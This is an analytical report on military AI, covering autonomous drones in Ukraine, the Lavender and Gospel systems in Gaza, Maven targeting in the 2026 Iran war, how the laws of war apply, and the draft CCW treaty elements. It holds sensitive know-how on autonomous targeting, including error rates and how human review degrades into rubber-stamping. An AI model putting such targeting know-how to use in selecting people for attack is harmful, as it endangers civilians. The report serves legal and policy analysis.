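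The code shows what the drone could look for, but not what the software was doing in the last seconds of this flight, and only one side in the war has the wrecks. Russia has very probably used autonomous weapons against targets on the ground, but nobody outside the war has confirmed it.

Russia may now be using the same technology against Kyiv on a larger scale. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia struck the city on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that when jamming disrupts these drones, some keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel, while others are programmed to strike anywhere (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a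 Financial Times report).

A drone that keeps searching for a target fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. One that dives wherever it is does not, because it hasn't selected a target, though it may be just as dangerous to the people below. Beskrestnov also said that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Jamming can therefore spare the intended target but leave another building in the city at risk. A drone killed at least four people at a shopping centre in Kyiv on 3 December, but it is not publicly known whether software picked that building.

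Reports of a first autonomous attack had appeared once before. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to Libya's government had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to the operator, and newspapers around the world took this to mean that a robot had chosen to kill. But the panel did not identify a strike in which that happened, or a victim. The manufacturer's chief executive later said the Kargu-2 attacks only after an operator presses a button. The panel's description could also apply to a drone that finishes an attack on a target a person has picked, and no public evidence has settled the matter. The evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case is much stronger because investigators know the date of the attack and have a wreck and some of the code.

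### Target recommendations in Gaza

Israel's best-known systems are for decision support. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, but with the system they produced 100 in a day.

Another system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Officers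 then had to find the person, often at home with family, and a pilot or crew carried out the strike.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers and the military agree that a person was involved before a listed target was bombed, but they disagree about how much that person did. The officers' evidence deserves weight because, although they were anonymous, they had used the system and several described the same practice. Their evidence covers the first months of the war and can't show what every unit did or what the army does now.

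The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen almost 200-fold by March 2024 from its level before the October 2023 attack. It also reported a near miss in which the only seemingly incriminating item in some people's files was a spreadsheet with the Arabic word for "finals" in its title. The spreadsheet listed about 1,000 students taking an exam. An intelligence officer caught the mistake by opening the file and reading it, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds.

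### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States has been unusually open about using AI in the war with Iran. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that the military confirmed in March that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reported that senior officials also said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS called a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

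The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. That is about 340 a day, which is consistent with the CSIS figure cited by Al-Monitor (2026) of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

These numbers are better evidence about the campaign than about the software. American and Israeli intelligence had been watching Iranian bases for years, and much of the target list was probably ready before the first aircraft took off, so a thousand strikes in a day doesn't mean that Maven found a thousand targets that day. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of Maven's language tools rose by more than 4,000% during the campaign, but it declined to give examples of what staff did with them. The Pentagon and Palantir, which built Maven, also declined to discuss the system's performance with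 Al-Monitor.

A large language model inside Maven can answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to CSIS, that model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude to spy on Americans on a large scale or to run weapons that kill without human involvement. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged the label in court. The dispute was not about Maven's usual work, in which people order the strikes.

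On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, mostly students. An American investigation found the United States responsible, according to officials quoted in The New York Times and cited by Klare. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the military has not officially acknowledged this. The building had once been part of a military complex, and Breaking Defense cited reports that out-of-date intelligence led to the strike.

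It is not publicly known whether Maven put the school on the target list, whether a person did so years earlier, or who checked the entry before the strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. If old intelligence was the cause, though, the same thing could have happened with paper files. An officer who approves a target based on an old record is formally in control but doesn't know what the missile will hit.

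The Yeshiva World reported that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Software could compare each entry with recent pictures and flag a building that now has a playground. People under pressure tend to skip this tedious work.

### What armed forces gain

The most impressive figures on the advantages of military AI concern speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, CSIS reported. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven at the start, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Palantir's chief technology officer claimed that one person could now do in two weeks what had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, according to Rudaw.

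Most of these figures come from people who built, ran or sell the system. They measure how much work each person gets through, not how many targets were correct. Fast targeting also hasn't won the Iran war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

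The case for automatic guidance on drones is stronger. CSIS reported that it raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two, which is consistent with Ukrainians telling CSIS that one or two drones now achieve what used to take eight or nine. Training, which once took far longer, now takes between half an hour and a day. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and companies, not a published trial, but the reported improvement is so large that there would still be a real advantage even if the companies had exaggerated considerably.

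A pilot can also avoid jamming by steering a drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it and gives off no signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that cable-guided drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable is heavy and cuts the drone's range and payload, so it can't replace automatic guidance everywhere. But the National Guard's use of these drones shows that an army can resist jamming on a large scale and keep a person in control until impact.

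Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to limit how many it puts at risk. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people operated all of these machines remotely. Working from a distance made the soldiers safer without requiring machines to pick the targets. Autonomy would offer a further benefit if it let one soldier manage many drones, or if no control link could reach the area.

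Claims of greater precision are the weakest part of the case. A hit rate shows how often a drone reaches its target, which may be the wrong one. Even by that measure, CSIS noted that the drones are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tested the claim by examining early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because commanders may have changed how often and where they struck, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI makes strikes safer for civilians.

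### How carefully people check

Stanley told his audience that a human "will analyze the situation" before a strike. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that some experts fear this check is turning into a rubber stamp. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the war with Iran, because the Pentagon hasn't published how many people checked the targets or when. A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't rule out proper review, since many people can check targets at the same time. Twenty people working around the clock could have given each target almost half an hour, and staff could have reviewed some targets weeks earlier.

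An officer's account of 20-second reviews in Gaza is rare direct testimony, and it covers one system at one stage of a war. Nothing comparable is public about the crews who launch Molniyas or the staff who use Maven. The software probably records how long each target stays on a reviewer's screen and how often reviewers reject targets, but armed forces keep these records secret.

Even those records would need interpreting. If reviewers accepted 99 out of 100 suggestions, the software might be very good, or the reviewers might have stopped checking. To find out, someone would have to slip known mistakes into the list, such as a school the software labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argued that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and this test would show whether they do.

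## Do the existing laws of war already cover these weapons?

States agree that the existing laws of war cover these weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, limit whom and what armed forces may attack and how. They apply to any weapon, including those that nobody had imagined when states wrote the rules. The expert group's draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), adds that the duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. But states wrote most of these rules assuming that a person would pick a target and then attack it, and lawyers dispute how well the rules work when a person launches a weapon first and software picks the target later.

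### The rules, applied to a drone that hunts trucks

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy's supplies and has a drone that can patrol ten kilometres of road for an hour and attack any military truck it detects. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern the attack. A separate duty, the weapons review, governs whether the army may field the drone.

Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, but only while destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A baker's van is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but usually not on its way home. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian.

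A pilot watching a video can make this judgement about one van at one moment, but the commander of the truck-hunting drone has to make it at launch, about vehicles nobody has seen yet. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the commander must therefore ensure that every strike the drone could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole hour. The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack because no person can assess anything after that, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree on this point. On its reading, a weapon that targets the signature of an enemy submarine is fairly unlikely to hit a merchant ship. A weapon that targets ordinary utility trucks borrowed by soldiers is much riskier, because families flee in similar trucks.

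Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander can't know whether the drone will find a truck alone on the road or beside a queue at a market. The military advantage also changes, since destroying the first truck may block the road, while destroying the tenth may achieve very little. The ICRC accepts that a commander can sometimes weigh several strikes together, for example when a group of munitions attacks the radars of one air-defence system. Strikes on unconnected trucks need separate assessments. Software may be able to estimate how many people are near a truck, but the law has no formula for how many would be too many, so somebody has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

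Precautions are the practical steps for following the other two rules. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The attacker must also warn civilians if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both military and humanitarian needs. The ICRC argues that this can oblige a commander to choose a different weapon if that would let a person intervene before the strike. If a cable-guided drone could reach the road, for example, the commander would need a good reason to send one that nobody can recall.

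Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the truck-hunting drone would need to know how its software behaves at dusk, in rain, under jamming and when the enemy sets out decoys. The ICRC says that a change to the way a weapon selects targets requires a new review. The drone used in Zaporizhzhia was apparently a modified Molniya, so Russia, as a party to the protocol, should have reviewed it separately. Russia has not published any such review.

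### An illustrative example with 2,020 vehicles

In a hypothetical example, an area holds 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones. Software flags 95% of the military vehicles, which makes 19, and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones, which makes 40. About two thirds of the 59 flagged vehicles are civilian. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98% of all vehicles correctly. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by a hundred to one, so even a 2% error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

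Suppose a reviewer checks each flag before anyone fires. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the false flags and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, about 18 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones remain as targets. If the reviewer approves every flag, all 59 vehicles remain as targets, the same result as when an autonomous weapon attacks every vehicle the software flags.

| Who checks the flags | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
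|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a reviewer who approves everything | 19 | 40 | 68% |
| A hurried reviewer who catches half the false flags | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Nobody, but only 20 civilian vehicles are in the area | 19 | 0.4 on average | 2% |

Much of the difference between these reviewers is how long they spend on each vehicle. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each name on the Lavender list. At that pace, one person would get through 59 flagged vehicles in about 20 minutes. At five minutes a vehicle, it would take almost five hours, and many of the vehicles would have moved by then.

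The law doesn't set a permitted error rate, but it requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target. A flag that is wrong two times out of three leaves obvious doubt, so the commander would have to presume that the vehicle is civilian until someone finds out more. If a careful reviewer is available, the commander has a feasible way to spare 36 civilian vehicles and must use it. Verifying a target means looking for information that could stop the attack, so signing an approval form doesn't meet this duty. After the careful review, almost one strike in five would still hit a civilian vehicle, so the commander would have to consider other feasible precautions, such as looking again from another angle or waiting until the vehicles reach a military camp.

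In the last row of the table, the same software makes far fewer mistakes on a road that most civilians have left. This gives some support both to the ICRC, which wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, and to the American view that what matters is how and where people use a weapon.

The American reading of the law leads to much the same conclusion about the 59 vehicles. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States wrote that soldiers may rely on autonomous targeting only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they have been diligent depends on how well the function is expected to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is. In the example, the software performs badly and a reviewer is available, so only great urgency could begin to justify skipping the check. Washington and the ICRC would both object to the attack, but they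 disagree about whether a treaty should rule it out in advance.

### The case that current law is enough

The United States argues that the law binds the people who use a weapon, so they must make the legal judgements and the weapon does not have to. It says critics often misunderstand this. American forces have for decades used the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and the Phalanx gun, all of which can select and engage targets. The US submission describes this history as free of legal controversy.

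Air-defence systems such as Patriot have a long history of lawful use, but this offers limited reassurance because they mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, which are easier to tell from civilian objects than trucks on a road are. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. These incidents show that a weapon with a long history of lawful use can still kill people by mistake, though they don't show that the weapon was unlawful.

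Washington also warns that a ban could backfire by leaving armies with cruder weapons. Better sensors and software could let an army hit a particular vehicle instead of shelling the whole car park. This is a serious argument, but the evidence from actual wars is thin so far, as Shabibi's work on Somalia suggests, although that study concerned targeting software and not autonomous weapons.

In its submission, the United States objects to "meaningful human control" partly because an operator can control every part of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement, for example by "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. The reviewer who approves all 59 flags fits this description. The United States would instead require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the situation.

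Russia reaches the same conclusion with more emphasis on sovereignty. It wrote in its 2024 submission that existing law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate use of these weapons, and that responsibility lies with the official who assigns the mission and orders it. It accepts human control as an important limit but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Its list of possible methods includes timely deactivation and limits on types of target, duration and area. The ICRC asks for very similar limits but wants them to be binding.

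Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives other states little reason to trust its choices. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an analysis on Articles of War, a law-of-war site run by the US military academy at West Point, points out that Russian pilots have used cable-guided drones to hunt civilians. It reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025, and that these casualties had risen by 120% in a year. But the example is also awkward for supporters of a treaty, because it shows that human control and clearer rules don't protect civilians from an army that wants to kill them. The pilots had full control of the drones, and existing law plainly forbids what they did.

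### What new rules could add

Users can't foresee how some software will react. It may keep learning after launch, for instance, or dozens of drones may respond to one another and behave as a group in ways no single drone would. The law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and the ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do.

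The ICRC argues that states should ban these weapons even if they are already illegal, because states disagree about what the general rule forbids, and a government can accept the rule and still approve almost any system. Landmines are the obvious precedent. The ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to them, yet armies kept laying mines that a child could set off as easily as a soldier. States agreed specific restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, and most gave up anti-personnel mines altogether under the 1997 treaty.

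The United States prefers to spell out how the existing rules apply before deciding whether any gap remains. In 2024 it said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. That order is reasonable, but the expert group has spent years on the first step and produced a text that can be read as showing either that a gap remains or that none does. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the first five prohibitions in an earlier draft largely repeated existing law. If so, states that already claim to obey the law would give up little by making the prohibitions binding, but they would also gain little protection. Human Rights Watch therefore wants the prohibitions strengthened.

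The flexible American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Defense Department directive. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate panel proposed specific requirements, such as human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Frequent updates make sense when technology moves this fast, but other countries can't rely on a safeguard that one government can rewrite in three months.

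American diplomats have nevertheless held to the flexible approach. Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reported that in March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that a weapon shooting down incoming drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. They are right, but a treaty could set different requirements for those two cases, as the law already does for sea mines and landmines.

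National reviews are a weaker safeguard than both governments suggest. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges only the protocol's parties to carry them out. The United States is not a party, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Israel and Turkey, where companies make the Harpy and the Kargu-2, are not parties either. Even among the parties, only a minority are publicly known to have a review procedure. Russia points out that Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or require a state to publish the result, and concludes that states need no common procedure. But without these requirements, two states could also review the same drone, reach opposite answers and never have to explain why.

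Software is also hard to review. A reviewer can test one shell and expect the next thousand to behave in much the same way, but a drone's targeting program may work well in a desert and badly in a suburb, and the army may change it every few weeks. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review would already lead to many of the limits it proposes, so it isn't asking states to replace reviews, and a treaty would set out what reviewers should look for.

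### Who answers for a strike nobody intended?

If the truck-hunting drone kills a family in a delivery van, the state that launched it is still responsible under the law of state responsibility for any breach by its forces, even if no one meant to kill them. In practice, states rarely compensate enemy civilians, and the family's surviving relatives may have no court that will hear their claim.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what a particular person intended or knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must generally show intent and knowledge. A commander who sends the drone in order to kill civilians commits a war crime, even if the drone is autonomous. A commander who knows that the drone will hit civilians in the normal course of events probably does too. In the example, a commander who has seen the calculation could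 hardly deny knowing that civilian vehicles would burn.

Now suppose the commander knew only that the software finds "95% of military vehicles". The commander may have been careless, but carelessness is usually not enough for a conviction in The Hague. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The engineer who wrote the code never chose to attack anyone. A manufacturer may have hidden a defect, much as the maker of the Lohatla gun failed to pass on a known fault. Commanders can also be punished for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, but that rule doesn't apply here because a drone can't commit a crime. Lawyers call this difficulty in holding anyone responsible a responsibility gap.

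The United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. It says that the ordinary rules on state and individual responsibility still apply, that no one can escape responsibility by blaming a machine, and that logs could make investigations easier. If investigators had a record of what the Zaporizhzhia drone detected and who set its search area, they would know far more than they can learn from the wreck.

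People can be held to account for launching a weapon they couldn't control, and often should be, so Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes too far in arguing that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Gaps in accountability also arise with other weapons. In the strike on the school in Minab, people apparently relied on old intelligence, and quite possibly nobody committed a crime. Autonomy makes such cases more likely because it spreads the relevant knowledge among programmers, testers, buyers and commanders, each of whom may have acted reasonably.

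A treaty could narrow the gap by setting limits that a prosecutor can check. If the law barred the truck-hunting drone from roads with civilian traffic, a prosecutor could try to show that the commander had sent it there, without having to prove that the commander wanted to hit the van. States would still need to make breaches a crime under their own laws, as the landmine treaty requires. This is a better argument for a treaty than the claim that current law lets everyone go free.

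### Weapons aimed at people

Laurent Gisel, speaking for the ICRC in August, called for a ban only on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target human beings, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The ICRC would regulate other autonomous weapons.

The case against targeting people rests on how quickly their legal status changes. Soldiers become protected when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of someone who puts down a rifle and raises both hands. To a sensor, this may look much like someone about to lift a weapon and shoot. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others as an offer to talk. A civilian's status can also be hard to judge, because a man who steals rifles from a base loses his protection if he is helping the enemy, but not if he means to sell them.

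If a swarm of autonomous weapons keeps attacking everyone in a trench and can't recognise surrender, nobody may survive to be taken prisoner. Under the laws of war, an army may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Using the swarm could break that rule even if everyone in the trench was a lawful target when the swarm took off.

Defenders of existing law can reply that an artillery shell doesn't recognise surrender either, and artillery is legal. The comparison has some force, especially for a weapon that attacks within seconds of launch. But a gunner who sees the enemy surrender has to stop firing, and a drone that arrives an hour after launch needs some equivalent of that gunner. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones whose pilots saw their gestures, could consider what they meant, and led them to Ukrainian lines.

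In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also warns that governments could use anti-personnel systems for policing. Human rights law permits force in policing only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a much stricter test than the one for attacking an enemy soldier. The laws of war alone would not settle such cases, since much policing takes place outside armed conflict.

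On balance, the ICRC has a stronger case for banning weapons that target people than for most of its other proposals. The general rules might lead to the same result if every commander applied them conscientiously, but commanders would have to predict how frightened or injured people will behave an hour later. A ban wouldn't depend on that prediction, but it would also cover the rare cases where an army could be confident that only active fighters were present.

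### The dignity argument

Another objection, which would apply even if an autonomous weapon obeyed every rule, is that a person should make the decision to take a life and bear the moral weight of it. Its best-known advocate was Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings when he wrote *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). In that report, he conceded that robots might have some advantages over soldiers, since they would not kill from panic or revenge. But JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quoted him as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death.

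Heyns asked states for a moratorium while they worked out an answer. When he presented the report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, he warned of "mechanical slaughter", according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Governments had never before discussed the subject in an international forum. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that an ICRC expert made a similar point in August 2026, saying that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

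Critics reply that war's victims have never been treated with much dignity. A bomber crew may kill people it never sees, and someone who dies under the rubble gains nothing from a person having released the bomb. By Heyns's standard, some existing practices would be wrong too, and he could accept that. An officer who approves a name on a list in 20 seconds hardly bears the moral weight of the decision, but on Heyns's view that is a reason to make the officer slow down rather than remove the officer.

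Another reply is that if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers, refusing to use it on principle would mean more civilian deaths. The United States argues roughly this when it says that using a technology that protects civilians better is likely to be more ethical than holding it back. This is a real difficulty for Heyns, because the families of those extra victims might not care who or what had made the decision. His defenders can answer that we accept such limits on machines elsewhere. Most people would not want a computer to pass death sentences, for example, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than a jury.

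Russia argues that the principles in the Martens Clause can't by themselves justify banning a weapon. The clause, a provision in the laws of war, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no specific treaty applies. Russia may be right about current law, where the clause is too vague for a commander to determine from it which drones are illegal. But states can turn a moral conviction into law by treaty whenever enough of them agree. They did so in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though such lasers can be aimed very precisely at soldiers.

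### What if the machine were perfectly accurate?

If the software in the vehicle example flagged all 20 military vehicles and no others, the argument based on false alarms would no longer apply, and no reviewer would be needed to catch them. Most worries about unpredictable targeting would also disappear. But an army would still have to prove that the weapon was perfect before trusting it, and only a good weapons review could do that.

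Recognising a vehicle is easier than judging whether an attack on it is lawful. A weapon that identified army trucks perfectly would still attack one taking wounded civilians to hospital, unless it could also detect what the truck was being used for. If a machine could always identify who was protected, including anyone trying to surrender, the ICRC's main objection under the laws of war to targeting people would no longer apply. Proportionality would still be a problem, because even with a perfect count of bystanders, a person would have to decide how many deaths would be excessive, either at the time or beforehand when the software was written.

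If an autonomous weapon never made mistakes, the responsibility gap would shrink, because it mainly concerns accidents, and a strike on civilians would be the responsibility of whoever ordered it. Heyns's argument would still apply, since he objected to the machine's role in killing, however accurate it was. The ICRC's concern about misuse would also remain, because perfect recognition would make an anti-personnel weapon more useful to a government that wanted to kill particular opponents.

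## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit and require?

States have not begun writing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they have agreed on a list of what one could contain. The expert group adopted the list, which is the last version of its rolling text, by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists earlier versions from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September.

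The list is not legally binding. On 3 September, France reminded the other delegations that it was a compilation of elements that could form an instrument later, not a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Still, any treaty that came out of the CCW would probably start from these elements.

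### Two tiers

The text takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons completely and allowing the rest under restrictions. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025, noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a treaty of this kind. The approach is a compromise between having no new rules and banning every autonomous weapon, including the guns that protect navy ships from missiles.

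The structure has wide support. Switzerland told the group on 3 September that it would check whether the text kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". The American delegate liked this test and thought the draft met it. His main concern was whether the draft stated existing law correctly.

Governments that support two tiers can still want very different treaties, because they may disagree about which weapons the first tier should ban. Law-abiding armies would give nothing up if it banned only weapons that are already illegal, but some would have to change their plans if it also banned autonomous weapons that target people.

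### Which weapons count

The December 2025 text of the CCW expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers any weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Engaging a target means attacking it. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. It also counts if it only damages objects, so the word "lethal" in the group's title excludes very little.

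Delegations argued over this definition until the last day. In *Make It or Break It*, Varella (2025) described a September 2025 session at which the chair produced a new version midweek. The version in the 2026 report uses the words "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, shortly before the group adopted it, the chair said he read those words to mean that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function.

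The American navy's Phalanx missile-defence gun is an autonomous weapon under this definition, even when its crew aims it by hand. It would still be legal, but it would be in the second tier, so the navy that uses it would have to test it and keep people responsible for it. Some delegations had proposed a definition based on a system's purpose or primary function. A navy could then have argued that the Phalanx falls outside the rules because it exists to protect ships, and a company could have argued the same for an armed drone sold mainly for surveillance. The chair's reading rules out both arguments. However, another clause allows states to exclude types of weapon later, and missile defences are the obvious candidates.

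The definition is harder to apply to mines. A landmine with a pressure plate attacks whatever steps on it. It arguably selects a target, since no person chooses the victim, but it hardly identifies one, so the word "identify" probably excludes it. A sea mine that compares a ship's sound and magnetic field with stored patterns does identify its target and would be covered. Excluding landmines would not leave a very serious gap, because other treaties already restrict them.

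The definition is hardest to apply to drones that resist jamming. A drone that can only follow the one truck its operator locked onto falls outside it. A drone that picks one truck from a column of five that its operator marked would also fall outside it, because the report makes an exception for a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the operator tells the drone to attack any military truck on the road, it falls within the definition, because the software determines which vehicles belong to that category.

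The exception is reasonable while the five trucks stay together. If the link fails and the trucks mix with civilian traffic, the drone has to pick them out on its own, and it can make the same mistakes as an autonomous weapon.

The definition also excludes decision-support systems such as Lavender and any weapon that can't fire until a person approves each target, even if that person approves carelessly.

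### What the text prohibits

The December text prohibits using an autonomous weapon in three situations. The first is when the weapon can never be used lawfully, for example because it is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. The second is when users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require in the circumstances. The third is when users direct it at civilians or civilian objects.

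The second prohibition is the most useful because it depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself. An army that programmed an autonomous weapon to strike anywhere once jamming disrupts it, as some Russian drones reportedly do over Kyiv, could not predict which building it would hit. But the same program might be lawful over empty sea.

The three prohibitions cover use only. A fourth paragraph in the December text said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used in compliance with the laws of war. It allowed them to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. He added that the paragraph could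 return in future negotiations.

Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers pass such weapons on. They were right to object, because without the paragraph these elements would prohibit using an unlawful weapon but not building or exporting one. Even the CCW's short protocol on blinding lasers bans transfers as well as use.

### The same drone, sent after radars and after people

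For weapons that pass the first tier, the December text says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, but it doesn't set any figures. These limits could apply, for example, to a hypothetical drone that carries four small missiles and can circle for six hours.

An army first sends the drone to destroy air-defence radars in a square of 20 by 20 kilometres. The square also contains five civilian radars, at an airport and a few weather stations. The software has a 0.1% chance per hour of mistaking each one for a military radar. Over a six-hour mission, that gives 0.03 expected mistakes (5 × 6 × 0.001), or about one every 33 missions.

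The army then loads different software and sends the drone after enemy fighters. The same square contains 20,000 civilians, or 50 per square kilometre. At the same error rate, the drone would mistake civilians for fighters 120 times in six hours. That rate is optimistic, because people look more alike than radars do.

| Mission | Civilian radars or civilians in the area | Expected false identifications |
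|---|---|---|
| Radars, 400 km², six hours | 5 | 0.03 |
| Radars, 100 km², one hour | 1.25 on average | 0.001 |
| People, 400 km², six hours | 20,000 | 120 |
| People, 1 km², one hour | 50 | 0.05 |

Limits on area and duration similarly reduce how many civilians or civilian objects the software could mistake for a target. A shorter mission also leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

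A limit on the number of strikes doesn't make any of them more accurate. At 20 false identifications an hour, the drone could fire all four missiles at civilians within about 12 minutes, unless it found real fighters first. If a person must check the result of each strike before the drone can fire again, that person can end the mission after the first mistake.

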